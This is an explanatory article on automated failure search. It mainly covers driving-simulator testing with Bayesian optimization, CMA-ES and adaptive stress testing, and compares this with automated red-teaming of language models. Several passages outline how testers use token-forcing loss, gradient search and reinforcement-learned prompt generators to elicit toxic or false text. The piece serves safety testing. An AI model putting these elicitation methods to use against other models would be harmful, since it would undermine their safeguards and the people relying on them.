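# Search methods for finding AI failures in driving scenarios and in text

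## Searching for failures in a driving scenario and in a prompt

Automated failure search tests systems that are too complex to check by reasoning about their design. A program runs the system on an input and uses the result to propose another input that is more likely to make the system fail. Engineers use this method to test the driving software of automated vehicles in simulated traffic. They also use it to test language models, the programs behind chatbots, which continue a text one token (a word or word piece from a fixed vocabulary) at a time.

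Testers of driving systems and testers of language models have the same underlying task but use different tools. Driving testers usually search over numbers such as gaps, speeds and sensor noise, and use general-purpose optimisers or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to choose which numbers to try next. Testers of language models search over words, commonly by following gradients through the model or by having a second language model write the prompts.

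Searching for failures is a loop. The tester chooses an input, runs one trial on the system under test, and measures an objective, a number that represents how close the system came to failing. The search method then uses the results so far to choose the next input. The loop stops when the budget runs out, or at the first failure if the tester needs only one. A trial is one simulation run of the vehicle, or one pass through or query to the language model (the target model).

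In driving, the search for a single failure goes by the name of falsification. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write it as

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \text{ such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

Here x is a disturbance trajectory, the list of everything the tester makes the surroundings do during the run. The function f is the simulator with the vehicle in it, which turns x into a history of positions and speeds, and ψ is the set of histories that satisfy the safety requirement. One counterexample is enough to show that the vehicle can violate the requirement. Finding none increases confidence in the vehicle as the number of trials grows, but does not prove it safe. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, therefore classes falsification as sampling-based failure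 analysis and treats formal methods separately.

Automated red-teaming applies the same search to a language model, using a program to look for prompts that draw undesired responses. The formula still holds if x is a prompt, f is the target model and ψ is the acceptable responses. But ψ is harder to define for text, because a simulator can detect collisions unambiguously, while somebody has to decide what counts as a false or toxic answer. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) object that most earlier work assumed a ready-made way to recognise failures. They argue that if a tester can already recognise failures with little effort, the developer could filter out the bad text, and the search adds little.

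### Two input spaces

In a cut-in, another car changes lane into the space just ahead of the vehicle under test. Two numbers can describe it, the gap at the moment of the lane change and the difference in speed between the two cars. A gap of 20.1 metres gives almost the same run as a gap of 20.0, so the result of each trial helps predict the results of trials with similar values.

A twenty-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can be any of 32,000^20 sequences, or about 10^90. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which would raise the count to about 10^94. A token's number is only its place in a list, so token 4,001 need not resemble token 4,000 in meaning or effect. Even with the smaller vocabulary, replacing one token in a prompt can produce about 640,000 different prompts, and the numbering doesn't help in choosing which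 to try.

The number of possible inputs alone does not distinguish the driving scenario from the prompt. A computer that stores the gap and the speed difference as 64-bit numbers can represent up to 2^128 cut-ins, more than 10^38, but this does not make the search difficult, because almost all of them are near-copies of one another. Some driving scenarios also need more than two numbers. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) simulates a left turn at a T-intersection in steps of 0.18 seconds. At every step, the search picks one of seven disturbances for another car: none, one of four changes in acceleration, a flip of the turn signal, or a flip of the driver's hidden intention to turn. Twenty steps, less than four seconds of traffic, allow 7^20 sequences, about 8 × 10^16. Unlike the accelerations,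 the turn signal has no natural order. A driving scenario can therefore look much like a sentence, which makes it harder to attribute the whole difference in search methods to the difference between numbers and words.

### Three objectives

A bare pass or fail gives a search nothing to follow until it has already succeeded, so testers replace it with a graded number.

For driving, that number is usually robustness, a signed margin to violating the safety requirement. If the gap to the car ahead must always stay above 2 metres, robustness is the smallest value of the gap minus 2 over the whole run. A run with a closest approach of 5 metres scores +3, and one that ends in contact scores −2. Testers write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, and compute robustness from the formula piece by piece. Corso and colleagues warn that robustness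 can be non-smooth and that variables with large magnitudes can dominate it. In the example, a kink can arise when a small change of input shifts the closest approach from one moment of the run to another.

Token-forcing loss serves the same purpose for a language model. The tester chooses a phrase that a failing response would contain, typically its opening words, and computes the negative log of the probability that the target model produces it. A probability of 1 in 100 gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 1 in 2 gives 0.7. The loss reflects small improvements in the prompt long before the model is likely to produce the phrase, and calculating it doesn't require generating any text. However, the loss only measures how likely the phrase is, and a response may open with it and continue harmlessly, or fail in different words.

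The third objective, the judge score, comes from a classifier or language model that reads the response and rates it as a failure or not. Casper and colleagues used the confidence of an ensemble of five classifiers, and one of their experiments shows how poorly the score can track actual failures. They searched for prompts that make a GPT-3 model state falsehoods. When they trained the judge on an existing set of true and false claims, the search learned to produce toxic nonsense, which the judge reliably labelled false. When they trained it on 20,000 human-labelled statements from the target model itself, with an extra label for "neither true nor false", the search found prompts about American politics and responses that touched on topics common in misinformation. Even these labels were unreliable, since the two people who labelled each statement agreed on only 60.5% of them.

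Of the three measures, only robustness has a built-in failure threshold. Its sign shows exactly whether a failure occurred, provided the written requirement is the right one. Token-forcing loss has no such threshold, and the tester has to choose one for a judge score. An attack success rate, the share of test goals for which a search found a failure, therefore means little without the name of the judge and the size of the budget.

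### The random baseline

The simplest search ignores the objective and draws inputs at random. If each draw fails with probability p, the chance that the first failure occurs on trial k is (1 − p)^(k−1) p, and the average number of trials needed to find a failure is 1/p. If one input in a thousand fails, the search takes a thousand trials on average, and about three thousand for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Random sampling is therefore hard to improve on when failures are common, but it takes too many trials to be practical when they are very rare.

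The share p depends on the sampling method as much as on the system. At the T-intersection, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer ran two random baselines. In one, a hard acceleration by the other car had a probability of 0.001 per step. In the other, all disturbances were equally likely, so the same acceleration had a probability of 1/7. For a collision that required hard accelerations at two particular steps, 1/p would be a million trials under the first baseline and 49 under the second, with the same vehicle. Anyone who claims to have beaten random search therefore has to state which sampling distribution the random search used.

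Casper and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a generator of prompts that elicit toxic text from the language model GPT-2-xl. A toxicity classifier flagged under 1% of the text the model produced unprompted, and an average of 31% of its completions of the generator's prompts. By the 1/p rule, finding one failure takes more than a hundred samples without the generator and about three with it. This comparison favors the generator because it leaves out the trials spent on training. The gain also depended on a reward term for variety, without which the generator collapsed into repetitive prompts and the toxic share fell to zero.

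### What a trial costs

Search efficiency is the number of failures found per unit of effort, so it depends on the unit chosen. Driving testers count simulation runs or simulator steps. At 0.18 seconds per step, a ten-second run takes about 56 steps. Steps are the fairer unit for methods that can return a simulator to a saved state and continue from there, because these methods simulate only the part of the run that they change.

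Testers with black-box access to a language model count queries, each a prompt sent and a response returned. Testers with white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal values and gradients, count forward passes, which compute the output probabilities, and backward passes, which compute how the loss would change with each internal value. The usual estimate, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, is that a model with N parameters uses 2N arithmetic operations per token in the forward pass, one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and 4N in the backward pass. The estimate omits the computation that grows with the length of the text, which stays small while the text is short compared with twelve times the model's width, the length of the vector it keeps for each token.

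The backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass because it computes two sets of gradients, one for the weights and one for the inputs of each layer, as *CWM* (2025) explains in its derivation. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* attributes half of the 4N to each set. A tester who searches over prompts doesn't change the weights, so needs only the input gradients. The conventional figure of 4N for a backward pass is therefore probably an overestimate for a well-written attack.

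For a model with 7 billion parameters, the forward pass over a 100-token prompt and a 20-token target phrase takes about 1.7 trillion operations, and the backward pass takes another 3.4 trillion. A query with the same prompt and a 200-token response takes 4.2 trillion, and a judge of equal size that processes the whole exchange takes another 4.2 trillion. One judged query can therefore take more operations than one gradient computation, so a table that lists "queries" for one method and "steps" for another does not compare equal amounts of computation. No such formula exists for a driving simulator, whose computation depends on how much of the world it models.

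### The no-free-lunch theorem

Is there a search method that is simply better than the others, whatever the system under test? Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that there is not. In the notation of Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, slightly adapted, any two search methods a and b satisfy

$$\sum_{g} \delta\big(k,\, c(Y(g,m,a))\big) \;=\; \sum_{g} \delta\big(k,\, c(Y(g,m,b))\big)$$

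The sum runs over every possible objective function g from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values. Y(g, m, a) is the list of values that method a has seen after m distinct trials, and c is any measure of performance computed from that list, such as the lowest value so far. The symbol δ equals 1 when its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side of the equation counts the functions on which a method scores exactly k, and the two counts are equal for every k. The methods include random search, and Wolpert (2020) notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that a favourite method loses to random search on as many functions as it wins on, when each win and loss is weighted by its size.

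The equality is stated for "every possible objective function", and Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition. It holds over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that any shuffling of a function's objective values among the inputs yields another function in the set.

For example, if one of four inputs fails, it may be any of the four, and a trial reveals only pass or fail, then every method that avoids repeats needs 2.5 trials on average. This follows from Igel and Toussaint's formula (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) for |X| inputs of which n fail, which comes close to 1/p when many inputs fail. Suppose instead that the four inputs are in a row and the objective is the distance to the failing one. Shuffling these distances generally produces values that are no longer distances, so the set of possible objectives is not closed under permutation. A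 tester who starts at one end can work out the position of the failure from the first trial and needs 1.75 trials on average, compared with 2.5 for a tester who works along the row without using the distances.

Wolpert and Macready stress what that last tester's case shows, that structure in a problem helps only if someone knows about it and builds it into the method. They also caution that benchmark wins show how a method does on the benchmark's problems and give little reason to expect the same elsewhere.

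The theorem does not show that all methods are equally good in practice. Igel and Toussaint show that limiting how steeply the objective can change between neighbouring inputs is enough to break the condition, and that almost no sets of functions satisfy it unless the sets of inputs and values are small. According to *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), whether the result carries over to continuous inputs depends on how it is generalised. The theorem also assumes that each trial returns only one objective value, and Wolpert and Macready count distinct trials and ignore clock time. White-box search falls outside the theorem because a gradient provides far more than one value per trial.

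Anyone who reports that a search beats random sampling should name the structure it exploits or the extra information it receives. Five candidates could explain the split between driving and text. Smoothness would favour numerical optimisers in driving, because nearby scenarios have similar robustness, so the results of a few trials can predict many others. Sequential structure would favour methods that build an input step by step, since a half-finished scenario may already show whether it is heading for a collision. Gradients could account for the token-by-token searches on language models, where white-box access lets the tester see which substitutions look promising before trying any. Prior knowledge may help an attacker model, a language model that writes test prompts, because it starts from fluent text and avoids nearly all of the 10^90 sequences. Training lets a policy or an attacker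 model store the results of past trials in its weights and reuse them on the next target.

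## Smoothness: Bayesian optimization and CMA-ES

Bayesian optimization and CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) are numerical optimisers that driving testers use. Both work best when nearby scenarios have similar outcomes. A simplified, made-up cut-in scenario shows how much that similarity can help.

The gap at the lane change is g metres and the closing speed is v metres per second. The vehicle under test reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 m/s². It closes v metres while reacting and another v²/12 metres while braking, so the smallest remaining gap, which serves as the robustness, is

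$$\rho = g - v - \frac{v^2}{12}$$

Suppose the gap in a cut-in ranges from 15 to 60 metres and the closing speed from 0 to 12 m/s, with all combinations equally likely. Collisions occur only at closing speeds above 8.7 m/s and gaps below 24 metres, and they make up about 2.7% of possible cut-ins. Random sampling therefore needs about 38 trials on average to find one.

Now suppose the tester knows that changing the gap by one metre changes the robustness by 1, and that changing the closing speed by one metre per second changes it by at most 3. The tester runs one trial at 51 metres and 6 m/s and gets a robustness of 42. A cut-in can fail only if it differs from this one by enough to lower the robustness by at least 42, which rules out 91% of the rectangle. If the tester had learned only that the trial passed, the result would have ruled out only that point.

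This is the strongest case for numerical search in driving. Igel and Toussaint also showed that this kind of structure, a limit on how steeply the objective can change, is enough for the no-free-lunch theorem not to apply. Testers seldom know the limit in advance, but Bayesian optimization estimates from the trials how quickly the objective varies. CMA-ES makes no such estimate and moves its sampling towards the inputs that have scored best.

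### The Gaussian-process surrogate

Bayesian optimization fits a surrogate model to all the trials so far and uses it to choose the next one. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown robustness values of any set of scenarios as jointly normal random variables. A function called the kernel sets how strongly two scenarios are correlated. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, use the squared exponential kernel:

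$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{(x_i-x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\right)$$

Here d is the number of parameters, s is the typical size of the variation in the objective, and ℓᵢ is the length scale of parameter i. Two scenarios one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two length scales and about 0.01 at three. A long length scale is therefore an assumption that the objective changes slowly along that parameter.

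After n trials with results y, the model gives every untried scenario x a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

$$\mu(x) = m + k_*^\top K^{-1}(y-m), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = s^2 - k_*^\top K^{-1}k_*$$

K holds the kernel values between all pairs of past trials, k₍*₎ holds those between x and each past trial, and m is the mean assumed before any trial. Near past trials, the predicted mean is close to their results and the variance is small. Far from them, the predicted mean approaches m and the variance approaches s². If the simulator gives slightly different results for the same input, the tester adds a noise term to the diagonal of K.

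Awasthi and colleagues choose the length scales that make the observed results most probable under the model. This probability penalises flexibility as well as poor fit, so very short length scales, which could fit any data, are not automatically chosen.

The tester still needs a rule for turning predictions into a choice. A popular one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new trial would beat the lowest robustness so far, ρ*, counting a worse result as zero:

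$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (\rho^*-\mu(x))\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z=\frac{\rho^*-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The first term is large where the model predicts low robustness, and the second is large where the model is uncertain.

One step on the cut-in shows the two terms at work. Suppose the tester has run three trials: 51 metres and 6 m/s, with robustness 42; 33 metres and 6 m/s, with robustness 24; and 51 metres and 12 m/s, with robustness 27. To keep the arithmetic short, set the length scales to 18 metres and 6 m/s, s to 15, and m to 31, the average of the three results. The model then gives these predictions:

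| Candidate | Predicted robustness | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Actual robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 m, 12 m/s | 20.3 | 9.5 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| 24 m, 11 m/s | 20.0 | 10.9 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| 15 m, 12 m/s | 23.6 | 13.6 | 5.6 | −9.0 |

Across the whole rectangle, expected improvement is highest near the middle candidate, so the fourth trial goes there. It comes within three metres of a collision. Only about one random draw in 21 would do as well. The worst collision is at the corner, at 15 metres and 12 m/s, but this is too far from the first three trials for the model to predict it, so the model's prediction there returns towards the average. After the fourth trial, the model lowers its predictions for nearby cut-ins and chooses the next trial.

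These calculations take little time compared with a simulation run when there are few trials. An exact fit to n trials takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations, and the software repeats it for every setting of the length scales it tries. With 100 trials, each fit takes about 330,000 operations. With 10,000 trials, it takes a million times as many, and the matrix K alone has 100 million entries. Bayesian optimization therefore suits searches of tens or hundreds of trials better than searches of tens of thousands.

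### Ranking instead of modelling in CMA-ES

CMA-ES keeps no model of the objective. It keeps a normal distribution over scenarios and repeatedly shifts and reshapes it. In each round, or generation, it draws a batch of scenarios

$$x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(m,\ \eta^2 C)$$

where m is now the centre of the distribution, the covariance matrix C sets its shape, and the step size η sets its overall width. The method runs every scenario in the batch, sorts them by robustness, and discards the worse half. The better half determine the new centre as a weighted average, with the best scenario weighted most. They also change C so that the next batch spreads further in the directions in which good scenarios lay.

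Take the cut-in again, starting from the middle of the rectangle at 37.5 metres and 6 m/s, with standard deviations of 10 metres and 3 m/s and no correlation between them. Six is the usual batch size for two parameters. A possible batch is:

| Gap | Closing speed | Robustness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 m | 9 m/s | 11.3 | 1/2 |
| 33 m | 8 m/s | 19.7 | 1/3 |
| 33 m | 5 m/s | 25.9 | 1/6 |
| 42 m | 7 m/s | 30.9 | 0 |
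| 47 m | 5 m/s | 39.9 | 0 |
| 44 m | 2 m/s | 41.7 | 0 |

The new centre is 30 metres and 8 m/s, where the robustness is 16.7, down from 28.5 at the old centre. For the covariance, the method takes each good scenario's displacement from the old centre, forms the weighted average of the products of its components, and blends the result with the old matrix:

$$C \leftarrow (1-c)\,C + c\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(x_i-m_{\text{old}})(x_i-m_{\text{old}})^\top}{\eta^2}$$

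With a learning rate c of 0.2, the correlation between gap and closing speed goes from 0 to −0.13. The next batch will contain slightly more cut-ins that combine a short gap with a high closing speed, which is the direction in which the collisions lie. The full algorithm adds a second term based on the path the centre has followed over several generations.

The step size also depends on that path. The method widens the distribution when successive moves point the same way, because its steps are then too short, and narrows it when the moves cancel out. Here the centre moved 1.0 standard deviations, more than the average of about 0.8 for a random ranking, so the next batch would be somewhat wider.

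Only the order of the six robustness values affected the result. Any formula that preserves the order would have produced the same new distribution, which matters because testers often rescale their objectives. Corso and colleagues describe a falsification method that minimises −exp(−ρ) instead of ρ, to keep large robustness values from dominating. That formula turns the values from the three trials in the Bayesian example, 42, 24 and 27, into numbers within 10⁻¹⁰ of zero. A Gaussian process fitted to these numbers on the original scale would be almost flat, while CMA-ES would rank the trials as before.

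This tolerance has limits. The ranking is wrong if noise swaps the order of two runs, and the runs in a batch can't be ranked if all of them are scored only as passes. Ranking also discards the size of the differences between runs, so a near miss that ranks first in its batch counts for no more than the best of six uneventful runs.

CMA-ES carries information from earlier simulations forward in its centre, covariance and step size, so Gangopadhyay, Khastgir and colleagues go too far when they say in *Identification of Test Cases for Automated Driving Systems Using Bayesian Optimization* that it does not take those simulations into account. But it does not keep the individual trials, and with a budget of thirty simulations it would complete only five batches of six. It becomes more attractive when each simulation takes little compute and the tester can run a whole batch in parallel.

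According to Corso and colleagues, falsification software already includes CMA-ES, so the method is easy to connect to a simulator, but we can't infer from this how many trials it saves.

### Results in driving simulators

Gangopadhyay and colleagues applied Bayesian optimization to a low-speed automated vehicle approaching a pedestrian who steps out from behind parked cars. The search varied four parameters: the vehicle's speed, the pedestrian's speed, the crossing angle, and the vehicle's braking rate. Their objective was the distance to the pedestrian minus a 5-metre safety margin, which is −5 at a collision. They plot 22 trials, and the search found a collision at a vehicle speed of 58 km/h and braking of 3 m/s². They saw no violations when the vehicle braked harder than 5 m/s².

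The study has no baseline in the driving test, so we can't tell whether 22 trials is many or few. Failures may well have been common, because stopping from 40 km/h, the lowest speed in the search, takes about 21 metres when braking at 3 m/s², and the simulated radar had a range of 15 metres. Random sampling might also have found a collision quickly.

Awasthi and colleagues used a full grid search as a baseline for Bayesian optimization. They tested a motion planner on a two-lane highway behind a slower car, first varying three parameters (the two speeds and the initial distance) and then six, adding the vehicle's position in its lane, wind and road friction. The planner failed in two ways: it drove off the road, or its internal solver found no valid plan at the start. With three parameters, a grid of 1,331 runs showed where both failures occurred. Bayesian optimization, limited to 150 trials,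 reached each kind of failure in fewer than 100 trials by both mean and median, although some configurations missed one kind in some runs. With six parameters, the grid grew to 19,800 runs, and the authors claim a gain of two orders of magnitude over it.

But a grid is a weak baseline, because it runs every combination even after it has found both kinds of failure. Of the paper's 1,331 grid runs, 56 went off the road and 52 had no valid plan. If these shares hold for the whole parameter range, random sampling would find a first failure after about 12 trials on average and both kinds after about 37. With six parameters, 6,174 of the 19,800 runs went off the road and 720 had no valid plan, so random sampling would need about 3 trials for the first failure and 28 for both kinds. The Bayesian search ran 30 initial trials before using its surrogate to choose any. The search's gain over the grid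 therefore doesn't show that its surrogate did better than random sampling.

In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues search over much larger inputs. Each scenario in their simulator, MetaDrive, is a list of 461 numbers that describe a road of five segments and up to 40 other vehicles. The system under test is a neural network that steers and brakes from simulated sensor readings. Their method chooses both the scenario and the simulator's frame rate, lowering the frame rate when the surrogate predicts that this will hardly change the result. They report cost-effectiveness up to 16.8% better than ordinary Bayesian optimization. That gain comes from using less computation per trial, so it is little evidence of whether smoothness helps to find failures.

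These results show that numerical optimisers can find failures in driving simulators with modest budgets. They are much weaker evidence that the optimisers do so because the objective is smooth. Awasthi and colleagues provide more direct evidence by running the same search with a graded objective and with a pass-or-fail one.

### Jumps in the objective

Real driving objectives are not smooth everywhere. One more metre of gap may let a sensor detect the other car one frame earlier, and the vehicle may then brake instead of swerving. The robustness jumps at that point. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel either blurs the jump or fits it by shortening its length scale everywhere, which makes every other trial less informative.

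The objective can cross the collision threshold without a jump. In the cut-in example, robustness falls continuously from +1 through 0 to −1, and only the pass/fail verdict changes suddenly. The objective jumps when the tester optimises the verdict instead of robustness, or when the simulator stops at impact and so doesn't measure how severe the failure is.

Awasthi and colleagues compared a graded objective, the vehicle's largest sideways displacement, with a pass-or-fail objective, the status of the planner's solver. A displacement of 3.5 metres was the threshold for leaving the road. With the pass-or-fail objective, the surrogate had no useful information until the search found its first failure, and the search spread out over the parameter range. The graded objective led the search towards high differences in speed, where the vehicle overtakes and swings out furthest. The only one of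 the four configurations without outlying runs combined the graded objective with a choice rule that balanced exploring new regions against refining known ones.

The same graded objective also failed to detect the planner's other failure. When the solver found no plan, the vehicle never moved, and the simulation recorded its starting position of 1.75 metres as the largest displacement. Some of the clearest failures therefore scored the same as an uneventful drive. A smooth surrogate fitted to that score would lead the search away from these failures.

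Kinks, such as the one where one part of a requirement takes over from another, are easier to handle than jumps. Gangopadhyay and colleagues run a separate Bayesian optimization on each part of the requirement, so no surrogate has to model the switch between parts. They assume that each part is smooth by itself.

### Settling on one failure region

An optimiser that has found one failure may keep searching near it and miss others. Awasthi and colleagues tested two rules for choosing the next scenario, running each ten times with a graded objective and ten times with a pass-or-fail objective. The greedier rule, probability of improvement, picks the scenario most likely to beat the best result so far, however small the gain. It missed one of the two failure regions in five runs with the graded objective and in two with the pass-or-fail objective. The other rule, Thompson sampling, draws one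 random function from the surrogate and tests the point where that function is most extreme. The draws differ most where the model is uncertain, so the search keeps visiting unexplored areas. Thompson sampling found both regions in every run.

Even Thompson sampling performed poorly when the regions differed in size. In the six-parameter test, one run using only the graded objective took 472 trials to find the smaller region. Alternating between the two objectives on successive trials reduced both the average number of trials needed and the spread.

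A tester can also remove each failure region from the search space after finding it. Gangopadhyay and colleagues locate the objective's lowest point, then look along each parameter for the points where the objective returns to zero. They find these points by running the optimiser on the square of the objective, whose minima are the zeros. They cut out the box between the zeros, split the remaining space into smaller regions, and search each one. In the pedestrian scenario, this found several different collisions, including one with the vehicle travelling at 47 km/h and another at 60 km/h.

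The method needs much more computation as the number of parameters grows, because each box creates two new regions per parameter. On a ten-parameter mathematical test function, it identified 512 regions. The tester also has to use knowledge of the problem to make an initial guess for the width of a failure region.

CMA-ES has the same weakness because its single normal distribution can't stay concentrated on two distant regions at once, so testers restart it from different places. Corso and colleagues describe a hybrid form of Bayesian optimization that uses one Gaussian process over the whole space to choose areas to refine with local models. When a local search stops improving, the method moves to another area.

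Finding several failures still doesn't map the parameter space. Tu, Suo and colleagues, in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, want testing to divide that space into safe, unsafe and unknown regions. For that purpose, a trial in an apparently safe area can be more useful than a tenth collision, but an optimiser that seeks the lowest robustness will tend to avoid such areas.

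### Road layouts and hundreds of parameters

Like text tokens, some driving inputs have no meaningful distance between them. Osikowicz and colleagues encode the type of each road segment as an integer. If a straight road is 1, a curve 2 and a roundabout 3, a standard kernel treats a roundabout as more similar to a curve than to a straight road. Changing the first of the five segments can also move all the later ones, so a small change in the list can produce a very different journey. The encoding also uses −1 for absent vehicles, which a kernel treats as an ordinary value.

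Testers can work around this in several ways. They can search each layout separately, though the number of layouts multiplies quickly. They can use a surrogate built from decision trees, which divides the data by yes-or-no questions and does not need a smooth function. Osikowicz and colleagues include such surrogates in their evaluation. Testers can also keep the Gaussian process and design a kernel that measures similarity more suitably, which also works for text. In each case the tester has to define what counts as "nearby", which is already defined for a parameter such as a gap in metres.

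Having many parameters causes a separate problem, even when all of them are continuous. If each of d parameters is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the squared distance between two random scenarios averages d/6. With a length scale of 0.5 for every parameter, the correlation at that distance is exp(−d/3), which is 0.51 for two parameters, 0.0013 for twenty, and about 10⁻⁶⁷ for 461. With many parameters, past trials therefore provide almost no information about a typical new scenario. The surrogate returns the same mean and variance nearly everywhere, so expected improvement is flat.

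Gaussian processes can be effective above about 20 dimensions, contrary to a common rule that Osikowicz and colleagues repeat. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, found that ordinary Bayesian optimization improves drastically if its initial assumption about the length scale grows with the number of dimensions, d. *BO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for high-dimensional problems, calls this arguably the simplest solution so far and gives the growth rate as √d. In the calculation above, a length scale of 0.5 × √(d/2) would keep the typical correlation at 0.51 for any number of parameters.

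Part of the old difficulty with high dimensions may have come from the fitting procedure. If the length scales start short in a high-dimensional space, all the correlations are close to zero and stay there when the length scales change slightly, so the fit has no gradient to follow. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) identifies these vanishing gradients, caused by the way the Gaussian process is initialised, as a major source of failure. It also reports that choosing length scales by maximum likelihood is enough for state-of-the-art results, and that methods which encourage local search do better in high dimensions.

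The choice of kernel also affects performance. *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared kernels on eleven benchmarks. The squared exponential kernel often did poorly. Bayesian optimization with Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions and let correlations fade more slowly at long distances, was consistently among the best methods, even when compared with those designed specifically for many dimensions.

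These papers weaken the claim that many parameters rule out a surrogate, but the search space is still just as large. Using a longer length scale means assuming that the objective varies slowly along most directions. That is often plausible in driving, since a car 200 metres behind the vehicle seldom affects a collision ahead of it. If the outcome depends on a precise combination of dozens of parameters, the assumption is wrong and the surrogate will smooth over the failure. The good benchmark results therefore reflect the benchmarks' objectives as much as the method, and results in a driving simulator could differ.

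CMA-ES avoids the n³ computation needed to fit a Gaussian process, but it too has more to estimate as parameters are added. Its covariance matrix contains three separate numbers for two parameters and 106,491 for 461. The usual batch size for 461 parameters is 22, and a batch that small provides only a little information about the matrix. Restricted versions of the algorithm estimate only the variance of each parameter, so they ignore combinations such as a short gap with a high closing speed.

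Many parameters in a driving test describe the same quantity at successive moments. A ten-second run at the T-intersection has about 56 disturbances. Bayesian optimization and CMA-ES normally choose all of them before the run begins and receive one score when it ends. Corso and colleagues consider this the biggest drawback of such optimizers, because the space of complete disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. Such optimizers also don't use information from a run until it ends.

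## Sequence: tree search and reinforcement learning in driving

A collision usually takes several seconds to develop. For example, another car drifts sideways, the vehicle under test responds, and the other car's next move matters only because of that response. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats a failure as a path of disturbances and builds it one step at a time. Like Corso and colleagues, Lee and colleagues object to optimisers that choose the whole run in advance. They extend this objection to the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a sampling distribution to the best runs so far.

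Suppose only one of the 8 × 10^16 twenty-step sequences at the T-intersection leads to a collision. A search over complete sequences would need about 4 × 10^16 trials on average. If the tester could see after every step whether the latest disturbance was the right one, the search would need at most 140 attempts, one for each of the seven disturbances at each of the twenty steps. In real runs, early steps seldom indicate the outcome this clearly, so the benefit depends on how much they reveal.

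### Adaptive stress testing as a decision process

Adaptive stress testing, a method from Lee and colleagues, treats the search as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choices in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The state is the complete condition of the simulator, including positions, speeds and whatever the system under test holds in memory. The action is the disturbance x for the coming step, such as another car's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. The transition is one step of simulation, during which the system under test responds. The search method chooses the actions, and the vehicle is part of the environment. The formulation doesn't require a vehicle, and testers have also applied it to language models.

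The reward has three parts:

$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

Here d is the miss distance, for example the closest approach between two cars, and p(x | s) is the probability density that the tester's model assigns to disturbance x in state s. R_E is a non-negative constant. The search tries to maximise the total reward over a run. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total is the one with the most likely disturbances. The falsification searches described earlier can stop at the first failure, but adaptive stress testing keeps looking for a more likely one.

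The three parts need careful scaling, or a harmless run can outscore a collision. With R_E at zero, a three-step run that ends in a collision after disturbances with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 scores log 0.025, or −3.7. A three-step run whose disturbances each have probability 0.9, and which misses by 2 metres, scores −0.3 − 2 = −2.3. Lee and colleagues note that the gap between R_E and −d has to be large enough to prevent this. The version of the method in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) handles it with a fixed penalty for every run without a failure, and the distance term is optional. A penalty of 100 would lower the harmless run's score to −102.3.

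The miss distance enters the reward only when the run ends. Until then the reward depends only on how likely the disturbances are, which does not measure danger. The search therefore has to identify promising beginnings from how their runs ended.

### Growing a tree of half-finished runs

Monte Carlo tree search stores partial runs in a tree. Each node is a run up to some step, and each branch is a disturbance that continues it. Each trial has four stages.

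In selection, the search starts at the root and follows existing branches, choosing at each node the disturbance that maximises

$$Q(s,x)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

Q(s, x) is the average total reward from that point to the end of the runs that took this branch. N(s) counts the visits to the node and N(s, x) the visits to the branch. The square root is a bonus for branches with few visits, and c sets its size. In expansion, the search reaches a partial run that is not yet in the tree and adds it as a node. In rollout, it completes the run with random disturbances. In backup, it updates the averages along the path with the rewards from the completed run.

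Suppose a node has 100 visits and c is 100. One branch averages −200 over 60 visits, and another averages −250 over 5. Their bonuses are 28 and 96, which bring their scores to −172 and −154, so the search picks the second branch despite its worse average. If that branch still averages −250 after 20 visits, its bonus has fallen to 49 and the search returns to the first.

This rule breaks down when disturbances are continuous. There is always another untried value, and an untried branch has an unlimited bonus, so the search would try a new disturbance every time and never return to a promising one. Progressive widening prevents this by adding a disturbance at a node only while

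$$|X(s)| < k\,N(s)^{\alpha}$$

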